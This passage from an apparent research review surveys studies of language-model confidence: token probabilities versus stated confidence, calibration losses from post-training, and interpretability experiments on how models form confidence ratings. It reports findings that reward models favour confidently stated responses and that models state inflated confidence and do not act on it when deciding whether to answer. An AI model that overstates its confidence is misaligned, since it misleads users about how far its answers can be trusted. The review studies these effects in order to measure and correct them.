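- the method of combining token probabilities
- the correctness rule and the answer format
- a ranking measure such as AUROC alongside ECE
- the ECE estimator and its bins
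- confidence intervals for the gap, with a winner named only where the intervals exclude a tie
- the source and exact wording of any answer supplied to the model

The scoring context also matters after recalibration. When the researchers fitted a mapping in one context and applied it in the other, the Brier score was worse in all 20 settings than with a mapping fitted in the context where it was applied. The average increase ranged from 0.049 to 0.149, depending on the method and direction. An abstention threshold should therefore come from the context in which the system will use it.

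### Which published conflicts this could explain

Kim and Kang also reviewed 12 published comparisons containing 15 scores based on token probabilities or sampling. By their reading, nine of these scores came from prompts that did not ask for confidence and six from prompts that did. For four of the 15 scores, the papers did not fully describe the scoring context. Kim and Kang chose the papers for relevance, so these counts do not describe the field as a whole. They did not rescore the answers from the earlier studies, so they can identify possible causes of a conflict but cannot confirm the actual cause.

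Their experiments cover short answers in English, mostly from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They do not include closed models, reasoning before the answer, or long answers like those Müller and colleagues studied, for which stated confidence and P(True) both failed.

Ni and colleagues' result in favour of token probabilities fits the new findings fairly well. They read the probabilities under the prompt that had produced the answers, the condition in which token scores ranked answers best in the controlled test. They also fitted a threshold for token probabilities but not for the stated verdicts, which is a form of unequal recalibration. Either could have contributed to the result.

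Tian and colleagues' result in favour of stated confidence is harder to explain this way, because they compared it with agreement among ten samples, and Kim and Kang never tested how the prompt affects sampling agreement. For the same reason, it is harder to explain this way why Xiong and colleagues got the opposite result, when both studies compared stated confidence with sampling agreement for GPT-3.5. The way researchers join the points of an accuracy-rejection curve can also change a ranking, but that would not affect the ECE results in either study.

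Token probabilities outperformed verbalised confidence by a wide margin in Nikas and colleagues' multiple-choice tests. The scoring context is a less likely explanation here, because lettered options made most models much less sensitive to it. It could still explain the result for some of their models, since they tested the Qwen3.5 family and Qwen3.5-9B was the exception in the controlled test. Their penalty for unusable replies could also account for part of the margin.

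Tao and colleagues' results fit least well. They read token probabilities under the prompt that had produced the answers, yet stated confidence ranked answers better for all five OpenAI models. Their token score was an average over a whole explanation, which may have weakened it, but the controlled test covered only short answers. They also found that token probabilities were better calibrated for OpenAI's models, while stated confidence was better calibrated for most of the Qwen3 models. Because they used the same prompt and scoring method for every model, this difference must come from the models themselves, whether from their accuracy, their training or their response to the prompt.

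## What does training after pretraining do to each measure?

Some model families give different results even with the same prompt and scoring method, and post-training is a likely reason. Nearly every model in the direct comparisons had been post-trained. Base models, which have had no post-training, tend to assign well-calibrated probabilities to their answers. Post-training usually makes both token-probability and verbalised confidence too high, though researchers disagree about which stage causes this.

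### Base models start out well calibrated

The clearest evidence comes from questions with lettered options. Kadavath and colleagues tested their base models, the largest with 52 billion parameters, on all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench, a large and varied collection of tests. Calibration improved with size in almost every case, and including five solved examples in the prompt improved it further. The largest model was also well calibrated on LogiQA, a difficult test of logical reasoning, and on TruthfulQA.

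A model can be well calibrated even if it knows little. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested eight Pythia base models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on MMLU. All eight were only slightly more accurate than guessing, but ECE fell steadily with size as the larger models gave their answers lower probabilities.

### Why next-token training produces calibration

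Pretraining does not explicitly optimise for calibrated answers, but Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* how calibration could still arise. Their confidence score is the probability of the model's most likely meaning, which they estimate by sampling answers and measuring how often their meanings agree. With lettered options, this is the probability of the most likely letter.

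Suppose a model gives its main answer a probability of 0.7 on a large set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next. If each question has only two possible answers, the loss on these questions is

$$L(p) = -0.6\log p - 0.4\log(1-p).$$

This loss is 0.696 at $p = 0.7$ and reaches its minimum of 0.673 at $p = 0.6$, so training should push the model to lower its confidence on these questions to 0.6.

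For free-form answers, the model would have to lower the probability of every wording of its main answer. If $p(z \mid x)$ is the probability of the string $z$ after the question $x$, and $c$ is the model's confidence on that question, the adjusted probability is

$$\tilde p(z \mid x) \propto \begin{cases} p(z \mid x)\,e^{\tau(c)} & \text{if } z \text{ has the most likely meaning} \\ p(z \mid x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

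The function $\tau$ sets how far to raise or lower each level of confidence. Here, $\tau(0.7) = -0.44$ turns 0.7 into 0.6. The adjustment is the same for "Canberra" and "It's Canberra", so only their combined probability changes relative to other answers.

A model writes one token at a time, so it must start making this adjustment at the first token, before it has written any answer. This requires some estimate of how often it is likely to give each answer, but not of which answer is right.

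The full argument has three steps, and Nakkiran and colleagues prove only one of them completely:

- They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss on them.
- They assume that base models have already made any improvement that is easy to learn. Earlier work proves a weaker claim, in which the trained network is slightly larger than the networks needed to represent the improvements.
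- They argue that the adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict its own distribution of answers. They prove that a small circuit could then compute the adjusted probabilities, but not that training would find it.

The argument also covers only questions similar to the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues think TruthfulQA may be an exception because it is built around misconceptions. Kadavath and colleagues' largest model was well calibrated on it, but the prompt listed the answer options.

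### Testing the explanation

This theory suggests that base models should be well calibrated when they answer directly, but that either post-training with rewards or reasoning step by step before answering could break this calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments, using models with 0.5 to about 70 billion parameters from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama and other families. The questions came from TriviaQA, GSM8K, SimpleQA (factual questions chosen to be hard for earlier GPT models) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level maths). The researchers put five examples in each prompt and sampled 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1.

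Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word, a phrase or a sentence, including models with 1 billion parameters or fewer. The more accurate models were no better calibrated than the rest. Kadavath and colleagues did find that calibration improved with size, but they measured the probabilities of option letters. Small models may handle the lettered format badly, which would not affect free-form answers.

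Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, and most of these were overconfident. Base models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step about maths problems. For example, if 30 of 50 samples reach the right answer and the other 20 reach various wrong answers, the most common answer is right but its confidence is only 0.6. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K, but overconfident on the harder maths problems. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the effect of reasoning to the model being unable to predict its final answer until it has done the working.

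They tested this by training small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models. Each add-on had to predict the distribution of its model's answers from a GSM8K question alone. The models whose add-ons predicted most accurately were also the best calibrated. This supports the theory, but it is a correlation from one model family and one question set, and reasoning could affect calibration in other ways.

### Rewards push probability towards one answer

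GPT-4's option-letter probabilities became much less well calibrated during post-training. Their ECE on part of MMLU rose from 0.007 to 0.074. These figures count all four options for every question, so they are smaller than an ECE for the chosen answers alone. For example, if a model gives its chosen option a probability of 0.9 and is right 70% of the time, the gap for that option is 0.2. The other three options get about 0.03 each and are each right 10% of the time, so their gaps are about 0.07. The average gap over all four is 0.1, half the gap for the chosen option.

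GPT-4's post-training included reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers train a separate reward model to give higher scores to responses people prefer. They then train the language model to write responses that score highly.

Training for reward has a different effect on probabilities from training to predict text. Take the same two-answer questions, where the model's main answer is right 60% of the time, and suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. The expected reward is

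$$R(p) = 0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p.$$

The expected reward keeps rising until $p = 1$, so the model gets the most reward by always giving its main answer. Cross-entropy loss would penalise it heavily for this whenever the other answer was right. Xiao and colleagues (2025) call a related effect preference collapse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) describes preference collapse as ignoring alternative answers that may be correct.

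In practice, developers usually penalise the model for moving too far from its original probabilities. If the penalty has strength $\beta$ and an answer $a$ earns a reward of $r(a)$, the best new probabilities are

$$p_{\text{new}}(a) \propto p_{\text{old}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

For example, if two answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the first earns a reward higher by the penalty weight $\beta$, its probability rises to 0.80. With the same difference in reward, a weaker penalty would push it closer to 1.

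Some of this damage is easy to reverse. Kadavath and colleagues found that an RLHF version of their models gave badly calibrated probabilities, but dividing all its logits by the same temperature, 2.5, largely fixed the problem on three different tests. This suggests that RLHF had mostly stretched the differences between logits. For example, multiplying those differences by 2.5 would raise a two-option probability from 0.70 to 0.89, and a temperature of 2.5 would bring it back to 0.70.

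RLHF would stretch the logits in exactly this way if each answer's reward rose in proportion to the logarithm of its original probability. But if rewards depend on other things, such as an answer's style, a single temperature cannot undo the change. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature cannot fix.

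### Which stage does the damage?

Instruction tuning uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, so under Nakkiran and colleagues' theory it need not harm calibration, but Zhu and colleagues found that it did. They trained LLaMA-7B on either Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses generated by a GPT model, or OpenAssistant, a set written by volunteers. They measured the calibration of next-token probabilities on MMLU, ordinary text and the names of people and things in Wikipedia articles.

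Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse, and the harm usually grew with each of the three passes through the data. Training on Alpaca did more harm than training on OpenAssistant, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to Alpaca's more repetitive content. When they applied RLHF to the Alpaca-trained model, ECE did not rise significantly further.

Nakkiran and colleagues found the opposite in three related versions of Mistral-7B. The base and instruction-tuned versions were fairly well calibrated, but the version that had also been through direct preference optimisation (DPO) was badly miscalibrated. DPO trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model.

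Different training methods could explain much of this conflict. Zhu and colleagues ran RLHF with LoRA, which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. In their instruction-tuning experiments, LoRA harmed calibration much less than training all the weights did. RLHF may therefore have done little damage in their test because it changed the model so little.

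The harm from instruction tuning is also consistent with Nakkiran and colleagues' theory. Several passes through a small, narrow dataset can reduce the loss on that dataset while increasing it on new questions, and the theory links calibration to the loss on new questions. Nakkiran and colleagues give the same reason for overconfidence in some image classifiers, which developers often keep training after the loss on test images has begun to rise.

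The two groups also used different scores. Zhu and colleagues used next-token probabilities, while Nakkiran and colleagues measured agreement among 50 answers. Each group compared the stages using a single 7-billion-parameter model, so their results do not show which stage harms calibration more in other models.

### Both measures get worse

Nakkiran and colleagues' theory does not cover verbalised confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured both verbalised and logit-based confidence on MMLU, comparing the base and post-trained versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They ran the post-trained versions with and without the chat template, the formatting that separates the user's messages from the assistant's.

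The models chose an answer as usual for the option-letter score, but rated each of the four options separately for the other three scores. The table gives the average ECE across the six models.

| Confidence score | Base | Post-trained, no chat template | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option-letter probability | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 |
| Stated percentage | 0.393 | 0.548 | 0.608 |
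| Stated phrase | 0.340 | 0.453 | 0.501 |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that post-training made every score less well calibrated, and that using the chat template worsened calibration further, though by less on average. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points with post-training and by another 1.1 points with the template. They used finished models, so they could not separate the effects of instruction tuning and preference training.

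Calibration worsened most for Gemma 3 4B's option-letter score, whose ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.42 with the chat template. The model's accuracy was 58%, so giving every chosen answer a probability of 1 would have produced about the same ECE.

The option-letter row is not directly comparable with the others. When a model rates all four options, three-quarters of them are wrong, so a model that always stated 100% would have an ECE of 0.75. Gemma 3 4B came close to this with its stated percentages, at 0.71. (Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe the option-letter scores as covering all four options too, but some of the Brier scores are too high for that, so they probably cover only the chosen answer.)

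P(True) and the verbalised percentages can be compared because they cover the same options. In this test, P(True) was better calibrated, with a lower average ECE both before and after post-training. The ECE of both scores rose by about 0.2 after post-training.

### Reward models prefer high stated confidence

RLHF can also raise verbalised confidence directly. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this using pairs of responses, one better than the other. They added an instruction to state confidence from 0 to 10, then gave each response a random score of 7 to 10 for high confidence or 0 to 3 for low.

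When two responses differed only in their stated confidence, the reward models consistently gave the more confident one a higher score, whether the responses were good or bad. When the worse response stated high confidence and the better one stated low confidence, the reward models chose the worse response much more often than they did when neither stated its confidence. Ordinary preference data rarely include stated confidence, so reward models have little opportunity to learn when high confidence is justified.

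To test whether this bias affected language models, Leng and colleagues trained two versions of Llama 3 8B, the first with ordinary RLHF. For the second, they added a request for confidence to a quarter of the single-turn prompts, so that the reward model's scores depended partly on the stated confidence. The table compares both versions with the instruction-tuned model they started from. The models gave direct answers, and each cell shows accuracy followed by the ECE of stated confidence.

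| Question set | Instruction tuning only | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF with confidence requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.122 / 0.861 | 0.110 / 0.884 | 0.105 / 0.895 |
| SciQ | 0.873 / 0.093 | 0.911 / 0.068 | 0.904 / 0.096 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.718 / 0.208 | 0.764 / 0.173 | 0.775 / 0.222 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.411 / 0.461 | 0.465 / 0.425 | 0.441 / 0.548 |
| Object counting | 0.483 / 0.505 | 0.491 / 0.508 | 0.503 / 0.497 |
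| Professional subjects in MMLU | 0.480 / 0.431 | 0.505 / 0.408 | 0.501 / 0.495 |

Ordinary RLHF lowered ECE here on four of the six question sets because accuracy rose, although Leng and colleagues write that it made calibration worse. If a model is overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. By this estimate, stated confidence rose on all six sets, for example from 0.93 to 0.94 on CommonsenseQA, but accuracy often rose by more. For Mistral-7B, which gained less accuracy, ECE rose slightly on five of the six sets.

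The version with confidence requests gives much stronger evidence that the reward model's bias carries over. Its average stated confidence was about 0.99 or higher on every question set, and its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.52. The model stated almost the same number every time, so its confidence no longer helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Leng and colleagues also developed ways to correct the reward during training.

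### Models trust answers more when they appear as their own

Kadavath and colleagues point out that their base models had no explicit way to distinguish their own text from text someone else had supplied. A chat template provides this information, which affects confidence.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer either in the assistant's message, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. They asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. The table shows how much higher confidence and ECE were on MMLU when the answer appeared in the assistant's message than in the user's.

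| Models and measure | P(True) | Stated percentage | Stated phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six open models, confidence | +0.158 | +0.181 | +0.268 |
| Six open models, ECE | +0.098 | +0.179 | +0.261 |
| GPT-5.2, confidence | +0.076 | +0.112 | +0.222 |
| GPT-5.2, ECE | +0.077 | +0.087 | +0.113 |

The researchers call this an ownership bias, and suggest that the model treats having given an answer as a sign that it must have been confident in it. Sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with their users, would have the opposite effect, making them more confident in the user's answers. The researchers also found the ownership bias on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without answer options.

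In the multiple-choice test, the researchers placed each of the four options in the assistant's message in turn, including options the model would never have chosen. The wording also changed slightly, with the model rating "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other, so the measured effect could come from the wording as well as the position of the answer.

Moving an answer to the user's message lowers ECE mainly by lowering confidence. When the six open models stated their confidence as a percentage, the move lowered confidence by 0.181 and ECE by 0.179. The models were still overconfident. Only one of the four options can be right, but total confidence across the four averaged between 135% and 243%, depending on the confidence score used, compared with 198% to 315% when the answers were in the assistant's message. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not report AUROC, so it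 is unclear whether moving the answer also helps to separate right answers from wrong ones.

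## Why does a model's stated confidence differ from its token probabilities?

Post-training and prompt wording affect how high verbalised and token-probability confidence are, but the two measures also give low scores to different answers. Researchers have investigated why by comparing the two scores on each answer and by changing a model's internal state while it rates an answer.

### How closely the two scores agree

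Zhang and colleagues tested 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on eight classification tasks, with up to 200 questions per task. Each model chose an answer and rated its confidence from 0 to 10, and the researchers compared each rating with the softmax probability of the chosen option. The average correlation across individual questions was only 0.135, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

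Averages hide this disagreement. When each data point was the average for one model, task and prompt, the correlation between the two measures was 0.48. Much of that correlation came from instruction-tuned models scoring higher than base models on both measures. Among the instruction-tuned models alone, it was about zero.

A low correlation can also arise because stated confidence often takes only a few distinct values, which lets a single answer change the correlation substantially. Suppose ten answers have token probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. If the model states 80% for the least likely answer and 95% for the other nine, no answer gets a higher stated score than a more probable one, but the correlation is only 0.52. If the model instead states 80% for the answer with a probability of 0.5 and 95% for the rest, the correlation drops to 0.06.

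Token probabilities also cluster in larger instruction-tuned models, where the chosen option's probability is often close to 1. This leaves little variation for stated scores to correlate with. Zhang and colleagues found that the correlation between stated scores and token probabilities rose with size among base models, whose scores became more varied, but stayed flat or fell among instruction-tuned ones.

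Stated confidence and token probabilities can agree more closely without either being accurate. The average correlation between them was 0.172 for instruction-tuned models and 0.118 for base models, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence was clearly worse after instruction tuning, at 0.287 compared with 0.191.

When the researchers put praise, criticism or irrelevant text before the question, stated confidence rose and its correlation with token probabilities fell. Telling the model to report the probabilities from its final layer made no significant difference.

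Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a lossy channel that passes on only part of the information in the internal score. But stated confidence could also correlate weakly with the token probabilities if it came from a separate judgement of the answer.

### A copy or a separate evaluation?

Suppose a model wrongly writes that the Suez Canal opened in 1859, after assigning "1859" a probability of 0.9. Its stated confidence should be high if it is a readout of that probability, but could be low if the model evaluates the finished answer separately.

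*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) takes two hypotheses about confidence from research on human and animal decisions. In first-order accounts, confidence comes from the same evidence that produced the choice, while in second-order accounts it comes from a further evaluation of the choice, so the decision-maker can notice an error after committing to it.

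The researchers also asked whether the model computes its confidence only when the prompt requests a rating, or does so automatically as it finishes the answer and stores the result for later.

Language models process text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called activations, which can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. The timing question is testable because, if an answer comes before the request for confidence, the activations just after the answer cannot contain any information about the request.

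### Following the signal through Gemma 3

Kumaran and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, using TriviaQA questions. They gave the model a question and its own earlier answer, and asked it to choose a confidence phrase without reasoning. Its stated confidence was fairly good, with an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

In the prompt, they focused on the line break right after the answer and the final colon, where the model is about to write its confidence.

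In the first experiment, the researchers steered the model by adding the average difference in activations between high- and low-confidence answers to its activations at one position and layer. Steering at the line break changed the stated confidence most in layers 21 to 25, and steering at the final colon changed it most in layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token after the line break or at the colon before the answer, where the model computes the probabilities of the first answer token.

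The researchers used patching to test whether the line break held enough information to restore a lost rating. They first replaced the activations of the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, so that the model could no longer identify the answer. Answers that had received high confidence now got the lowest rating. Restoring the original activations at the line break brought back part of the lost confidence, with the largest effect at layer 25. Restoring them at the final colon brought back nearly all of it, but only after layer 30. In the reverse test, overwriting the activations at either position partly disrupted an otherwise normal rating.

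The researchers swapped activations between questions to test whether the line break stores information about confidence itself or only the content of the answer, from which the model later works out its confidence. When a high-confidence question received the line-break activations from a low-confidence one, the rating fell, even though the question and answer in the prompt were unchanged. The opposite swap raised the rating. Swaps between questions with similar confidence did not cause these shifts, so the line break must hold some information about confidence itself.

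Finally, the researchers blocked the connections through which one position reads from another. They used a shorter prompt for this, with ratings from 0 to 9:

- Blocking the final colon from reading the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than in a control test.
- Blocking it from reading the line break changed about 21%, with the largest effect in layers 30 to 36.
- Blocking the line break from reading the answer changed about 20%, in the earlier layers 22 to 28.

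The results suggest that the model evaluates its answer as soon as it finishes writing it, stores the evaluation just after the answer, and retrieves it when asked for its confidence. This is probably not the only route, because most interventions at the line break had only partial effects, and with the original, longer prompt, blocking attention from the final colon to the line break changed nothing. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that with the longer prompt, the signal travelled through some of the hundred or more tokens in between.

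### How much do token probabilities explain?

The timing alone does not rule out that stated confidence is copied from the token probabilities, since the model could store a summary of them. Kumaran and colleagues therefore measured how much of the variation in stated confidence the probabilities could explain. Six measures based on the answer's log-probabilities, including their average, together explained 10.0%, while activations at the line break explained 38.0%.

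This comparison favours the activations, which contain thousands of numbers rather than six. The share they explain also varies with the analysis, and is about 75% in another test in the same paper. Even so, token probabilities should explain much more than 10% of the variation in stated confidence if one were a copy of the other. The result is strong evidence against a simple readout of the answer's token probabilities, but it does not exclude a readout of some other feature of the model's output distribution.

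It is also unclear whether the extra information in stated confidence is useful. Kumaran and colleagues interpret it as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. But stated confidence was slightly worse than the answer's average log-probability at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75).

### Confidence and the decision to answer

In a follow-up study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran tested whether the extra information relates to the model's later behaviour. Models first answered a multiple-choice question, then rated their answer in a separate call. In a third call, they saw the question and answer again and chose whether to show the answer to a user or abstain. The rating prompt did not mention this choice.

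The main tests covered Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B, all without reasoning. Each model answered questions from MMLU-Pro and a four-option version of SimpleQA. The token score was the temperature-scaled probability of the chosen option.

Kumaran calculated two AUROCs for each confidence score. One measured how well the score separated right answers from wrong ones, and the other how well it separated answers the model kept from those it withheld. He called the difference the decision–truth gap:

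$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

| Result across the eight pairings | Token probability | Stated phrase |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for correctness | 0.62 to 0.80 | 0.53 to 0.65 |
| Decision–truth gap | −0.06 to +0.14 | +0.05 to +0.26 |
| Median gap | +0.02 | +0.13 |

Token probabilities ranked answers by correctness better than stated confidence did, and predicted abstention about equally well. Stated confidence was much better at predicting whether the model would keep its answer than whether the answer was right. Results were similar whether the model stated its confidence as a percentage or a phrase, except that Gemma 4 stated 100 for more than 98% of its MMLU-Pro answers, leaving almost no variation to analyse.

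The abstention prompt included warnings such as "better to be safe than sorry". Without them, GPT-4o withheld 35% of its SimpleQA answers instead of 72%, but the gap for stated confidence remained in nearly every pairing. Stated confidence also predicted the decision better than correctness in 15 of 16 tests on reasoning models.

### One signal with a threshold

Stated confidence could predict abstention better than it predicts correctness even if it were only an estimate of correctness. A model could estimate its chance of being right, state that estimate, and abstain whenever the same estimate fell below a threshold. Stated confidence would then predict abstention almost perfectly, but it would predict correctness less well, because some answers with a 90% chance of being right are still wrong.

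The ten answers graded at the start show how large this effect can be. Their AUROC for correctness was 0.71. If the model kept the five answers at 0.9 and withheld the five at 0.6, the AUROC for abstention would be 1. The gap would be 0.29, larger than any in the table, even though only one signal is involved.

Kumaran tried to rule this out by removing the information that stated confidence shares with token probabilities. He fitted a straight line to predict the stated score from the token score and kept the residual, which is the actual value minus the predicted value. If the line predicts 85% and the model states 95%, the residual is 10 percentage points. He then predicted the token score from the stated score and kept that residual too.

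| Average AUROC of the residual | Correctness | Abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Stated phrase, after removing token probability | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Token probability, after removing stated phrase | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The part of stated confidence that token probabilities could not explain predicted whether the model would abstain, but it separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence combines evidence about correctness with a separate signal of how ready the model is to commit to the answer.

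The test does not fully separate the two accounts. Kumaran expects a single-signal model's residual to be random error that predicts neither correctness nor abstention. But if the model abstains by applying a threshold to its stated confidence, any error in that confidence also affects whether it abstains. Suppose two answers both have a token probability of 0.7, but by random error the model rates one at 90% and the other at 60%. With a threshold of 80%, it gives the first answer and withholds the second. The residual then predicts abstention but not correctness, which is the pattern Kumaran found.

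This analysis therefore cannot distinguish a dedicated commitment signal from a persistent error shared by the rating and the decision. In either case, the part of stated confidence that differs from token probabilities contained almost no extra evidence of correctness. When Kumaran used all the scores together to predict correctness, typically about 2% of the explained variation was unique to the stated scores.

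Activations in Gemma 4 provide separate evidence about the decision. Kumaran trained probes, simple classifiers that take activations as input, on the position immediately after the answer, before the model had seen the abstention prompt. One probe predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the answer, the AUROCs were 0.68 for the decision and 0.53 for correctness, so most of the information about the decision appeared once there was an answer to evaluate.

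Kumaran also steered Gemma 4 with the part of the stated-confidence direction that had no overlap with the token-probability direction. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more often, which shows that something specific to stated confidence can affect the decision to abstain. But steering with the part specific to token probabilities also changed how often the model abstained.

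### Are accuracy and stated confidence stored separately?

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that models contain good information about their own accuracy but fail to use it when they state their confidence. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B.

One study sampled 50 answers to each question and measured the share that were right. It trained a linear probe to predict this share from the model's activations at the end of the question. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked to rate its chance of solving the problem, without first solving it. In Qwen2.5 7B, the probes explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence on new questions.

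Each probe defines a direction in the space of activations. The cosine similarity between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The similarity between these two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Comparing single directions can miss a relationship spread over several, so the researchers also compared groups of ten directions. The average angle between the groups was 76° to 80°, about the same as between random groups.

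Two quantities can be related even when their directions are perpendicular. Height and weight have perpendicular axes on a graph, but taller people tend to be heavier. The result also depends on how the directions are computed. When Miao and Ungar took the average difference between high and low cases instead of training probes, the similarity between the directions for accuracy and stated confidence reached 0.26.

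When the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, this similarity fell to −0.63. Miao and Ungar attribute the reversal to interference from reasoning. However, their printed prompt asks for the rating first, and they took the activations before the model had written anything, so there was no written reasoning to interfere. The request for a solution may have caused the change.

Steering gives better evidence that the stated-confidence direction has a causal role. On maths problems, it changed Llama 3.1 8B's average stated confidence from 45% to 18% or 86%, depending on the sign of the steering vector. Directions taken from base models also worked on their instruction-tuned versions, so post-training had not removed them.

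Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to set a target confidence for each question and steered the model towards it. On maths problems, this lowered Llama's ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 and Mistral's from 0.351 to 0.033. The improvement shows that activations contain useful information about accuracy, but not that the model would have tried to report it without steering. The probe learned to extract the information from labelled examples, and the steering made the model state the probe's estimate.

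### Heavy penalties rarely make models abstain

If stated confidence reflects a readiness to commit, we might expect a model to act on it when mistakes carry a larger penalty. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a method called RiskEval. Ten models answered questions from GSM8K, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard expert questions. Under the scoring rule in the prompt, a right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0 and a wrong answer lost $\lambda$ points.

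A model with confidence $c$ in its answer should expect to score $c - \lambda(1-c)$ by answering. This is at least 0 when

$$c \geq \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With a penalty of 1, the model should answer if it is at least 50% confident. With a penalty of 10 the threshold is 91%, and with a penalty of 100 it is 99%.

The models almost never abstained, even at the highest penalty, and their stated confidence barely changed. Telling them explicitly to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain made little difference. The table shows results on HLE for penalties of 10 or more. The researchers divided the scores by $1+\lambda$ so that they could be compared across penalties.

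| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions consistent with stated confidence | Score from own decisions | Score using the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.67 | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.51 | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 0.76 | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |

The last column gives the scores when a program, instead of the model, made the decision by applying the threshold to the model's stated confidence. Every model tested scored higher this way, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that the models had useful confidence estimates but failed to act on them.

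The HLE scores only weakly support that claim. All ten models scored below 0 even with the threshold, so they would have done better by never answering. Most of the gain could therefore have come from abstaining more often, whether or not the stated confidence identified the right questions to skip. The GPQA Diamond results are more convincing because GPT-5 mini did better than it would have by never answering. The threshold raised its score, averaged over all penalties, from 0.252 to 0.320.

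### Do these findings fit together?

Kumaran found that stated confidence predicts which answers a model withholds, whereas RiskEval tested whether a model withholds more answers as the penalty rises. Both findings can hold, because a model that always withheld its least confident 5% of answers would have a high AUROC for abstention even though its abstention rate never changed with the penalty.

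The procedures also differed. Kumaran's models reviewed a finished answer in a separate call, chose between two lettered options, and withheld 6% to 83% of their answers. The RiskEval models had to decide while answering whether to abstain. A separate review may make abstention easier, but no experiment has compared the two procedures directly.

Researchers who study activations disagree more about what stated confidence is. Kumaran and colleagues describe it as a sophisticated self-evaluation, while Miao and Ungar call the problem a readout failure. Cacioli also favours a readout failure, because a model's stated confidence can be nearly constant even when its token probabilities distinguish correct from incorrect answers well. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports that a small circuit inside the model inflates stated confidence and that intervening on it substantially improves calibration.

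These descriptions are compatible if a model's evaluation of its finished answer is only loosely related to whether the answer is correct, and the model then reports that evaluation as one of a few high numbers. The follow-up study supports the first part of this explanation, since activations after the answer predicted the model's decision much better than they predicted its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' results support the second part.

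The steering directions for stated confidence and token probability were closely aligned in Gemma 3, with a cosine similarity of about 0.80, even though that model has the most detailed evidence that stated confidence is not a copy of token probability. In Gemma 4 the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.48, so the separation between the two measures varies from model to model. Miao and Ungar compared stated confidence with accuracy, so these results do not directly contradict theirs. Their models also rated their chance of solving a problem before giving any answer, so the ratings could not have used the evaluation that Kumaran and colleagues found after the answer.

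The internal experiments all require access to activations, so they used open models, the largest with 31 billion parameters. Kumaran led both the Gemma 3 study and the follow-up, and works at Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemma models. The main Gemma 3 results recurred in Qwen2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model from Mistral, but no independent group has yet repeated the commitment experiment.

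The finding that stated confidence adds almost no information about correctness may also hold only for multiple-choice questions answered without reasoning, where token probabilities work best. Tao and colleagues found that GPT-4o's stated confidence ranked answers better than its token probabilities did when the token score was averaged over a written explanation. In Kumaran's tests of reasoning models, stated confidence had a higher AUROC for correctness than the token score in four of the seven cases where the two could be compared.

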